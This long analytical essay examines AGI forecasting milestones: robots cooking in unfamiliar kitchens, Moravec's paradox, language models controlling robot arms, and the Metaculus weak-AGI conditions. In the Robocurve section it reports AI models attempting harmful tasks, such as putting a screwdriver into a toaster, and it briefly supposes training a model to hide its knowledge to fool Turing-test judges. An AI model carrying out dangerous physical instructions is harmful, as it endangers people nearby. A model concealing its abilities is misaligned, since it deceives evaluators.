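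This microwaved breakfast would not count as a dish under the cook question, and the apartment would not count as an unfamiliar kitchen because the robots had trained there for up to a month. GigaAI had put a first batch of 100 robots into household testing and planned to open trials to more varied homes, including some with children or elderly residents, in the third quarter of the year. Those trials could be more informative than the demonstration. Shen and Du also cite people who had tried robot housekeeping and complained that a robot could take more than five minutes to tidy four books and over ten to fold one garment, and sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug.

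UniX AI, another Chinese company, began delivering its Panther robot to customers in the spring of 2026. A promotional video shows it frying an egg with a plastic spatula, making a bed, cleaning a toilet and finally washing its grippers, according to Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you*. The video doesn't show how often the robot fails when it tries to cook an egg.

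The most complete meal a robot has cooked so far may be a burger. On 16 November Alexander Koch, the founder of Tau Robotics, posted a video in which one of the company's humanoids unpacks the bags, prepares the ingredients, cooks, assembles a cheeseburger with lettuce on the side, and tidies up. The video has no cuts, but it runs at four times normal speed. More importantly, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports Koch's explanation that a remote operator guides the AI at different levels, so viewers cannot tell which decisions were the robot's own.

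Such arrangements are common in home robots that people can buy or hire. 1X, which is taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot, lets owners schedule an expert to supervise the robot remotely when it does not know how to do a job. This makes commercial sense because the customer gets a clean kitchen either way, but it also makes sales of household robots poor evidence of how close robots are to the cook standard.

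The table compares these demonstrations with the question's conditions. A dash means that the reports give no figure or do not address the point.

| Robot | Unfamiliar kitchen | Real cooking | Dishes | Speed | Failure rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar homes, but no kitchen chores | No | None | – | 44% of chores | None, according to Figure |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 | Yes, four for tidying | Parts of it, such as slicing and toasting | No full meal | Up to 5 minutes for an appliance task | No rate for whole dishes | Coaching beforehand for longer tasks |
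| Zippy | – | Yes | Several | About 60% of human speed | – | People peel and cut the ingredients |
| Xinjiang humanoid | No, a live show | Yes | At least two | – | – | – |
| SeeLight S1 | No, up to a month on site | Microwaving only | One breakfast | Under 8 minutes | – | – |
| UniX AI, Panther | – | Yes, a fried egg | One breakfast | – | – | – |
| Tau Robotics | – | Yes | One burger | Video shown at 4× speed | – | Remote operator |

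The column for failure rates is the emptiest, and the only percentage in it is for chores that have nothing to do with food.

Another demonstration shows why a single success cannot fill that gap. In January 2026 Figure showed an earlier model, Helix 02, emptying and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this took 61 separate actions, about twice as many as the 30-step dish above. A robot that got each action right 98.9% of the time would complete all 61 about half the time. One video therefore can't show whether the robot nearly always succeeds or fails half the time. Futurism also noted that nobody knew how it would do in a different, messier kitchen.

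### Changing the kitchen instead of the robot

Engineers often automate a task by making it easier. Cranberry farmers flood the field, shake the berries loose, and skim them off the water, so they do not need machines that look for each berry. Builders could do much the same with a household milestone, such as emptying a dishwasher and putting everything away without breaking anything. They could glue a radio tag to every fork, scan the plates in advance, keep the lighting constant, and put the cupboard within easy reach. They could even replace the conventional robot with a garage-sized machine that lifts out the cutlery with a magnet and sorts the rest on padded, vibrating trays. That machine would pass the test with almost no intelligence.

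Factories and warehouses are built on this principle. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods, works in an area without people and can hardly move around. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an older Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. But according to Market Business News, BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's wireless network.

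Purpose-built machines can already cook quickly, too. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) reports that one in Changsha, China, makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning. A forecaster who saw only a headline about an AI that cooks like a master chef might reasonably think robots had nearly met the cook standard.

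The question's wording blocks most of these shortcuts. The robot has to work in ordinary kitchens, which rules out the Changsha machine if it needs a kitchen built around it. Radio tags and scanned plates are of little use in a kitchen that was not part of the training unless the builders add them during the week of learning, and the wording gives that week to the robot, not its builders. The twenty recipes from an ordinary cookbook rule out a machine that makes only burgers. The requirement for three kitchens helps less, because the main criteria do not say who chooses them. A developer could pick three new apartments with the same fitted units and hob.

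The developer also seems free to choose the recipes and ingredients. Twenty stir-fries with different vegetables would be far easier than twenty dishes someone else picked at random, and the developer could buy onions already chopped. The criteria require some food preparation but don't specify how much of it the robot must do with a knife.

Kitchen appliances may be the largest loophole in the standard. Many people own a Thermomix, which weighs, chops, stirs and heats food in one bowl. A robot using one would only have to fetch ingredients, pour them in, press buttons and serve. If that cut a dish from 30 steps to eight, each step would need to succeed 99.87% of the time, which is close to what warehouse robots may already achieve with simple picking. Pouring cream in a stranger's kitchen is harder than picking boxes in a warehouse, but much easier than boning a fish. Metaculus administrators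 could object if the company brought the Thermomix, but they would have a weaker case if the kitchen already had one.

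## Whether failure to cook reflects missing intelligence or inadequate hardware

A generally intelligent AI might fail the cooking task only because it lacked good enough robotic hands. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the open letter in which Marcus proposed the task, writing that Marcus could win his bet even if AGI existed by 2029, because it might arrive "before any sufficiently dexterous robots". Marcus later left physical tasks out of his bet with Brundage, partly because neither man wanted it to depend on advances in hardware.

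The objection about hardware applies only if the robot fails, because a robot that cooks twenty dishes in strangers' kitchens must have an adequate body.

Another reader of the letter argued that intelligence needs a body, since every natural intelligence has one, and that eight years was too short to get from disembodied AI to embodied general AI. Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems without bodies, so not everything that people call intelligence requires one.

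A more modest reply is that acting in an unfamiliar place is part of general competence, because people do it every day. A cook in a stranger's kitchen has to guess which cupboard holds the colander, notice that the oil is smoking, and change the plan when the sauce splits. In a robot, software does all of this. Zhu Zheng, head of the SeeLight robot brand, told Shen and Du that dancing and flips rely mainly on a robot's "cerebellum", which developers can train in simulation, while housework depends on its "brain". He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company develops the brain software.

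A person with paralysed arms can't chop an onion, but nobody would doubt their intelligence, and they could tell someone else how to do it. If an adult with healthy hands still couldn't make an omelette after a week of practice, we would look for the cause in the brain. The better a robot's body is, the less its failure to cook resembles the paralysed person's.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. According to Shen and Du, Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, to explain why household robots struggle, since Go or mathematics can be easier for machines than grasping objects or folding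 clothes.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see, move and grab things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection built those skills into large parts of the brain that work without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought we were not yet very good at it, which is why algebra feels hard. Picking up a cup feels easy because we don't notice the work our brains are doing, but an engineer building a robot has to reproduce that work.

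Moravec's paradox is mainly about what the brain does when it controls a hand, though people sometimes cite it as a point about hardware. If Moravec was right, much of what we call dexterity is a form of intelligence, and a robot with excellent fingers would still need that intelligence.

One serious criticism is that the paradox rests on selected examples. People remember tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines, or the reverse, because the contrast is surprising. They pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as adding small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting a stock market. To show that the tasks people find easy are generally harder for machines, someone would have to choose tasks without knowing how machines do on them, and then compare human and machine performance.

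The evolutionary explanation also fits the order of events badly. Recognising objects by sight is far older than writing, yet programs rivalled people at naming objects in photographs years before they could write a good essay. The supply of data explains this better. The internet is full of labelled pictures and text, but hardly anyone has recorded the positions and forces of a cook's fingers. If data is the constraint, robots should improve as these recordings accumulate, and Figure's robots did far better at household chores after training on videos of people. Moravec could accept this, since training data may be how a machine gets what evolution gave us. But his explanation alone gives a forecaster little idea of how long machines will take to get it.

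### Putting a person at the controls

Teleoperation can test a robot's body separately from its software. If a person can cook a dish by controlling the robot remotely, its arms, hands and cameras are adequate for that dish. If the same robot then fails on its own, the problem is in the software.

The best-known early example is Mobile ALOHA, which Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University presented in January 2024. It has two arms with simple two-fingered grippers on a wheeled base and cost about 32,000 dollars. The operator stands behind it, strapped to the base, and moves a second pair of arms, which the robot's arms copy. People used it this way to cook a three-course Cantonese meal. After training on recordings of people controlling it, the robot could also sauté and serve a piece of shrimp by itself, though far from reliably. The software was therefore further behind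 than the hardware, which was already good enough to cook several dishes.

Tau Robotics' burger from November 2026 is harder to interpret because a remote operator shared control with the AI. The video shows that the robot's body can make a burger, but not how much of the work the AI could have done alone.

Anthropic made a cleaner comparison in June 2026 with robot dogs, although not in a kitchen. With some practice, people steering the dogs by hand could gently nudge a beach ball back to the patch of fake grass where the robots had started. The task requires quickly noticing when the ball is going off course and correcting it. Claude struggled with this, even though it controlled the same kind of robot.

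If a person first passed the cooking test by controlling the robot, a later failure by an AI system would be much more informative. In the earlier example, 95% of competent systems and 5% of others pass, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is generally competent from 10% to 0.6%. For a cooking test, those pass rates assume that the robot's body is adequate. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, and no system can pass with an inadequate body, a failure lowers the chance of general competence only from 10% to 5.6%. Once a person has passed the test with the same robot, a failure again lowers that chance to 0.6%.

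A remote operator's failure does not prove that the robot's hands are inadequate, because the video may lag or the operator may be unable to feel how firmly the robot is gripping. A teleoperated meal that took three hours does not show that the robot can meet the cook question's speed limit, and it is little evidence that the motors would survive 299 dishes. The most useful trial would time a professional cook making all twenty dishes by operating the robot remotely. Nobody seems to have published one.

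### A language model in an unseen kitchen

A common design for humanoid robots has three layers. A large model that understands images and text makes the plan. A smaller model, trained on many recordings of robot movements, turns each step into movement commands, and a controller coordinates the joints. HomeBody, a system from Stanford and the California Institute of Technology, does without the middle layer. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe how GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, directed a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before:

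1. The robot explores the kitchen. Astra decides where it should look, while cameras and a laser scanner record the room.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a digital copy of the kitchen. This serves as a memory of where things are when they are out of sight.
3. A person gives an instruction. Astra chooses one of a few ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down or opening a drawer, and selects the target.
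4. Other software works out the movement. If the hand misses, the robot tries another grip or stands somewhere else. If that fails too, it reports the problem and Astra makes a new plan.

One task was to gather the coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away the spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. Nobody told the robot where the medicine was. It searched its stored images, identified the drawer that held the medicine, opened it with its right hand and gave the person the medicine.

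HomeBody supports the view that planning carries over to unfamiliar places. The robot needed no training data from this kitchen, and a cook has to do the same kind of search on the first day in a new kitchen. The cook question allows a week of learning, which would leave ample time for this exploration.

But both tasks took place in a single laboratory kitchen, and neither involved a knife or a hot pan. The team had also supplied the skills, such as closing a hand around a carton, so Astra's success is little evidence that it could manage the finer movements that cooking needs. Berliner Zeitung reports further weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. Astra runs on remote computers, so the robot stands still between actions while it waits for a decision, and its finger motors overheat in longer use. Most of the videos are sped up, and part of the one showing the robot reaching into a drawer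 plays at 14 times normal speed.

### The same arms with different models

Robocurve, a start-up that measures what robots can do, keeps the hardware the same and changes the software. It sends camera images to a general-purpose model, which returns positions for a pair of robot arms. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi described a "huge jump" when Astra came out, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Berliner Zeitung reports counts for two of the tasks, citing another news site's report on Robocurve's tests.

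Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers a test of whether models refuse dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The test also recorded how often the models completed the tasks they attempted. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a fourth test, in which Robocurve kept the arms and the model the same and changed only the tools Astra used to control the arms.

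| Task | What controlled the arms | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | Claude Fable 5 | 5% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 20 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| A trickier task | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Dangerous tasks, when attempted | MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model | 6 of 71 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 of 80 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 97 |
| Stand three bottles upright | Astra, original controls | 5 of 10 |
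| | Astra, modified controls | 10 of 10 |

For the block and the bowl, the arms were evidently adequate all along, since a better model alone raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. The bottle test suggests that performance can improve even without a new model. Astra succeeded five times with the original controls and ten times with modified ones, which let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. If the new controls had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. They also cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four.

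The model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts at the trickier task, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. More importantly, a low rate could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the arms cannot do the task. The results would be much easier to interpret if a person had also tried the task by controlling the same arms.

### Hands, timing and judgement

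Hardware causes some failures. In the test with dangerous tasks, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Tom's Hardware reports that excluding those trials raises Astra's completion rate only from 61.9% to 64.5%, which implies that overheating caused about four of its 37 failures. The arms list at $2,999 each, and better motors might prevent most of the overheating. The change in MolmoAct2's rate implies that overheating ended about 12 of its 71 attempts, a much larger share than Astra's, so the risk may also depend on how the software uses the arms.

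Such breakdowns matter more for the cook question than these small effects suggest, because hardware reliable enough to cook one dinner may be far too unreliable to cook hundreds. An overheated arm presumably counts as a failure if it spoils the dish, just as a dead battery does. Overheating ended about 8% of Robocurve's trials, so a robot with the same problem would exceed the 1% limit even if its software never made a mistake.

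Grasping remains hard even in simulation, which removes wear and heat. On 25 November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for nine general-purpose models that wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid as HomeBody's. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 trials with a dishwasher, they put only five dishes in the rack. The robots that moved a box onto a shelf pressed it between their palms, without closing their fingers around it.

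The simulated hands have only three fingers, so their design could be part of the problem. But HomeBody's G1 could pick up cartons when its developers supplied a working skill, so poor control probably explains much of the difficulty with simpler objects. The newest models also do much better with the same simulated body. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 on the benchmark's ten tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work, while the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. Robocurve warns in its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that models that do well in simulation can do much worse in the real world, so the gap may be larger or smaller on real robots.

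There is less evidence about touch. A cook feels whether an avocado is ripe or a knife is slipping, and the robot that pulled noodles in Xinjiang used touch sensors to control the pressure of its hands. People cooked through Mobile ALOHA, whose grippers had no such sensors, so at least some dishes can be cooked through a robot by sight. In a separate trial with the simulated G1, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite a warning that it was fragile. Poor touch or careless planning might explain this. An experiment with and without the sensors could show which dishes need them.

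Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well when the movements were easy but the task required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It did badly when the movements had to be precise, as in putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models, which learn from recordings of robots moving, had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly ranked first because enough of the tasks required knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks might have changed the order. Cooking requires both knowledge and precision, since the robot must understand the recipe and also separate an egg.

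General-purpose models may be catching up on movement without much robot data. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with a range of robot bodies and control methods. The models were fairly good at writing programs for robots, but when they controlled an arm directly, the best succeeded only 5.5% of the time on a well-known set of tasks, according to Understanding Robots. A specialised model had scored 86%. Two months later Astra, with no extra training on robot data, completed 66.3% of the tasks in a different simulated test when it controlled the robot directly, and 74.8% when it could use a coding tool. The best specialised model on that test's leaderboard had scored 51.0%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

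Astra is still very slow. Under direct control, it took an average of 18.6 seconds to decide on each action, while specialised models need only milliseconds. The cook question allows 52 minutes for a meal that takes a professional 40, so a robot that otherwise worked as fast as the professional would have time for only 38 such pauses. The delay could also burn the food. HomeBody's approach reduces the number of decisions by leaving the details of each movement to faster software, and the modified controls in the bottle test did something similar.

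Reasoning seems to be the smallest obstacle for routine chores, but it is not solved. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an AI must learn to build structures from blocks with a simulated robot. Language models that predate Astra, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, solved some simple tasks but failed the hard ones, which require an AI to form hypotheses and try different strategies to learn more. The researchers found these abilities largely absent. A robot that finds an unfamiliar hob in a rented flat needs to experiment in the same way. Li told a Chinese magazine that robots still struggle with judgement and reasoning as well as movement.

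The evidence from 2026 therefore only partly supports the hardware objection. People have cooked by controlling cheap robots, and new software has made the same arms far more capable, so missing skill explains much of what robots cannot yet do in a kitchen. Heat and wear are a more serious problem for a robot that has to succeed 99% of the time, and nobody has shown how large that problem is for cooking.

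How much a "no" would reveal also depends on when a generally competent system arrives, because the hardware objection applies only while that system lacks a suitable body. OpenAI recently disbanded its separate robotics team because, it says, general models such as Astra can control robots directly. The company is developing its own humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in public in 2027. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that robots will still need small specialised models on board to work without a constant internet connection. If a generally competent system appeared in 2027, engineers would have two years or more to fit it to a robot and practise the recipes. If it appeared in November 2029, the cook question would probably resolve "no" however capable the system was.

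## Whether requiring several tasks of one system makes a better milestone

The weak AGI question has four conditions in order to exclude narrow systems such as RoBERTa, which could do little besides Winograd schemas and similar puzzles. By 2020 one program could resolve pronouns and another could navigate *Montezuma's Revenge*, but neither could do the other's task. Anthony asked for a single system that could do both, pass a Turing test, and do well on the SAT. The theory is that a system that meets all four conditions must be fairly general.

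### What the extra tests add

Bayes' rule supports the theory up to a point. In the earlier example, 95% of competent systems and 50% of the others pass the poor test, and a pass raised the probability of general competence from 10% to only 17%. Suppose one system has to pass four such tests and the results are independent. Competent systems pass all four 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and other systems 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Out of 1,000 systems, about 81 of the 100 competent ones pass, and about 56 of the other 900. Passing all four therefore raises the probability to 59%, nearly as much as passing one good test would.

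The assumption of independence is weak, because three of the four conditions involve reading and writing, and language models got better at conversation, pronouns and mathematics at about the same time and by much the same method. If every system that passes one of the written tests also passes the other two, the three together provide no more evidence than one, and a pass on the whole set raises the probability to only 29%. A fifth test would then help a lot if it measured a quite different ability, but not at all if it were another written test of the same kind. By this reasoning *Montezuma's Revenge* is the most valuable of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which the system has to act.

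Failing a four-task test is slightly less informative than failing a single test, because a competent system has four chances to fail. It lowers the probability from 10% to 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for a single test. A system that nobody has put through all four tasks has not failed, so its lack of a pass is not evidence of this kind.

### Why one condition can decide the answer

A conjunctive question can never be more probable than its least probable part, because every future in which all four conditions are met is also one in which the hardest is met. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities for some date: 95% for the Turing test, 99% for the Winograd schemas, 99% for the SAT and 60% for the game. If the four are independent, the probability of all of them is

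0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56

Even if the four conditions are not independent, the chance of meeting all of them must lie between 53% and 60%. It cannot exceed the 60% given to the game, and it cannot fall below 53% because the chances of missing each condition add up to 47% (5 + 1 + 1 + 40). The forecast therefore depends mostly on the game. Assuming independence, certainty about the other three conditions would raise the forecast only from 56% to 60%. Raising the game's probability from 60% to 90% would raise the forecast to 84%.

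Requiring all four conditions together can have a larger effect on dates. Suppose each of the four has an even chance of being met by the end of 2027. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is about 6%. The true figure would be higher because the same advances in AI help with several conditions at once, but the median date for meeting all four still can't be earlier than the latest of their individual medians.

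### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so nobody can settle this condition by winning it. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), reconstructs the rules of the finals from archived pages. The finals had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round, a judge exchanged typed messages with one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program won the silver medal if it fooled half of the judges. No program came close. The contest last ran in 2019, without judges.

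A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous. Anthony's wording is more durable because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone has to decide what counts as the same type.

With only four judges, the result depends heavily on chance. A program indistinguishable from a person would fool each judge half of the time, so it would fool at least two of the four, and win the medal, in only 69% of contests. A program that fooled each judge 30% of the time would win about 35% of contests. A single contest is therefore poor evidence, which gives some reason for the word "reliably" in the condition.

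The choice of judges matters even more. The organisers of the first Loebner contest advertised in a newspaper for judges, asking for little more than typing ability, and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science", according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Metaculus administrators, by contrast, want reasonably well-informed judges.

The best-known recent result is closer to the newspaper advertisement. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had students and online workers hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular human character, participants picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time after five minutes. A program with that success rate would fool at least two of four judges 94% of the time. But a Loebner judge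 had five times as long, and a well-informed one would have known what to ask.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because a judge who finds one weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, pointed out that GPT-4 was bad at most board games and that a judge could start one by text. The program must also hide knowledge that most people lack. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, gives the example of a question about the population of Norway. Most people would say they had no idea, so an exact answer looks suspicious. Developers could probably train a model to hide its knowledge, but companies have no reason to do this with the assistants they sell.

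Those arguments date from the time of GPT-4, and models are now far better at almost everything a judge might ask about. Nobody seems to have run a Loebner-style final with well-informed judges and a model from 2026, so the condition remains unproven.

Forecasters seem to regard the Loebner version as fairly easy for a Turing test. In late October 2025, the community prediction for the weak AGI question was 17 October 2027. Around the same time, the prediction for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. Weak AGI requires passing the Loebner version, so anyone who agreed with both forecasts must have expected that version to be passed well before the long one. The two groups were different, though, with about 1,700 forecasters on the first question and 175 on the second.

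### Pronouns and school mathematics

UNICORN passed the Winograd threshold in 2021, and current general-purpose models probably can too.

The SAT condition is in even less doubt. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. Strictly, that result didn't meet the condition, because OpenAI supplied the questions as text, with pictures only where a question needed them, and Anthony's wording allows only images of the pages. But newer models routinely read scanned pages. By Cotra's scoring, AI has also solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a school exam should not be difficult for it.

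The resolution terms have caused more trouble than the mathematics. Traders on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* discussed the old limit on how many SAT exams a system could have in its training data. One bet that every current language model had seen SAT questions, and that no developer would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". A related Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, closed with a community prediction of 70%. It was still unresolved in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out.

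### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player guides an explorer through an underground maze of ladders, ropes, skulls and locked doors. Its first level has the 24 rooms that the condition mentions. The explorer has to climb down, get past a skull and reach a key before earning any points. A program that learns by repeating whatever earned points almost never reaches the key by chance, so it rarely has any points to learn from.

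In October 2018 OpenAI published a way round the problem, called random network distillation, which pays a program for finding something new:

1. One neural network, which never changes, turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers.
2. Another network tries to predict those numbers. It learns only from screens that the program has already reached.
3. Its predictions are good for familiar screens and bad for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error shows how new a screen is.
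4. The program gets bonus points for large errors, which lead it towards rooms it has not visited.

OpenAI reported that the program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed about two billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, the condition's 100 hours come to 21.6 million frames, so the program used roughly 90 times as many. Uber's Go-Explore scored higher, averaging more than 43,000 points without any built-in knowledge of the game. It did this by saving promising positions and restarting from them, which a player with the standard controls cannot do.

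Forecasters predicted the early progress well. When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018, two months before OpenAI's result, the estimate was June 2019. They predicted later scores much less accurately. In early 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) was 1.08 million points for February 2023. The actual record was 43,791, about a twenty-fifth of the median and less than a third of the lower quartile. The record had been the same in January 2022, according to Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, so it had not risen in 13 months.

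The next step may have been hard, but researchers had also lost much of their reason to try. In 2020 AI Impacts' *Atari early* concluded that a larger milestone, beating professional game testers at every Atari game without game-specific knowledge, had probably been reached. A higher score on one game is hardly worth publishing once the field considers the whole set finished.

None of these programs could take the SAT. The condition requires a general-purpose system that learns the game in under 100 hours, and nobody seems to have published an attempt.

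The closest thing may be a run through *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, which an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play in September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra finished the game with 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571.18. The recordings last about 24 hours, or about two hours without the pauses for thought. A similar run at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not qualify, because CozyBlaze's software gave Astra the player's position along with the screenshots, and Anthony's wording allows "just visual inputs". The software also paused the game while Astra was thinking, which may be acceptable, since the condition limits the amount of play, not thinking time.

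The evidence on learning an unfamiliar game is better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. These environments wait for the player's next move, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time. Pausing *Montezuma's Revenge* between moves would remove most of that difference.

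Astra or one of its successors could therefore quite possibly meet the condition already. It may have an unfair advantage, because its training text probably includes walkthroughs of the game with maps of all the rooms. The condition doesn't explicitly forbid this, but an administrator might doubt that a system using a remembered map had learned the game from the screen.

### The claim that only the game remains

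On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on X that AI had met three of the four conditions and that only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) repeats his list, which names a different model for each condition:

| Condition | Model on Mollick's list | What its result lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | Long questioning by well-informed judges |
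| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | A score of 90% (it got 88.3% on the original schemas) |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | A test from page images alone |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | Any published attempt |

The use of three models is itself a problem, because the question requires one system. The Blockchain.News headline makes this worse by describing GPT-4.5 as close to the milestone, when the list credits it with only one condition. Mollick could reply that newer models generally keep the abilities of older ones, so a model that passed the Turing test in 2025 would also have met the pronoun and SAT conditions. That is very likely true, but it is an inference about one system from tests of others, which the word "unified" in the question is meant to prevent.

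The SAT condition is a score at the 75th percentile, meaning at least as high as the scores of three quarters of students, but the same article describes it as a score of 75%. By coincidence, the 2016 threshold of 600 is also 75% of 800.

Mollick's list is right in substance about the SAT and close enough on the Winograd schema, since better models have followed GPT-3, but it is too generous on the Turing test. At least two conditions, the Turing test and the game, were still open in February 2026. A forecaster who believed that only the game remained would have been too confident that the milestone would be reached early.

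### How the question changed

In January 2020 the question had a different title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its text described a system that met the four conditions as "an artificial general intelligence". The text also described the conditions as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than that of another Metaculus question, about parity between human and machine intelligence in a particular test.

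The title had changed to "weakly general AI" by the time Scott Alexander discussed the question in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The four conditions stayed the same. Our World in Data's copy from March 2023 has the new title and still requires a system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. The question no longer has that limit.

Metaculus does not seem to have explained either change. It may have retitled the question to distinguish it from the harder one about the first "general AI system". The limit on SAT exams had become almost impossible to check, because companies train models on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish what is in it.

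The new title changed what readers thought the date meant but not what forecasters were predicting, so a date for "AGI" in 2021 and the same date for "weakly general AI" in 2022 were forecasts of the same event. Removing the limit did change the event, which gave some forecasters a good reason to move to an earlier date even without news about AI, namely those who had allowed for the possibility that no developer would ever keep SAT exams out of its data. The community prediction combines forecasts made at different times, so a chart of it does not show how much of a shift comes from the wording.

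### A harder set of conditions

The other question, number 5121 on Metaculus, also requires one unified system to meet four conditions. A Manifold copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, sets them out:

- **Conversation.** The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send images and sound as well as text, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
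- **Assembly.** It must control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- **Knowledge.** It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject.
- **Programming.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

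The tasks in the harder question must be ones that "at least some humans" can do, while those in the weak AGI question should be easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder question is more lenient in one respect, because a single demonstration is enough for the conversation and the assembly.

Metaculus has also changed the wording of this question. By 15 March 2026, it had dropped the minimum of 75% in every subject and kept the average of 90%, according to the text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Because the exam questions cover 57 subjects, that minimum put 57 requirements into a single condition. A system with a 99% chance of reaching 75% in each subject, independently, would reach it in all of them only 56% of the time. One subject with enough wrong answers in its official key could also have blocked every system indefinitely. The Manifold copy still has the old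 text, although it is supposed to follow the Metaculus criteria.

Assembling the model car is the requirement that differs most from the weak AGI question. The robot must be able to do it "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so its builders may choose any suitable hands. This weakens the hardware objection to the cook question but does not remove it, because suitable hands must exist before the assembly can be demonstrated. In late October 2025 the community prediction for question 5121 was June 2033, four years after the date for the long Turing test. Both written tests are of a kind that AI has improved at quickly, so forecasters probably expected the robot assembly to take the longest.

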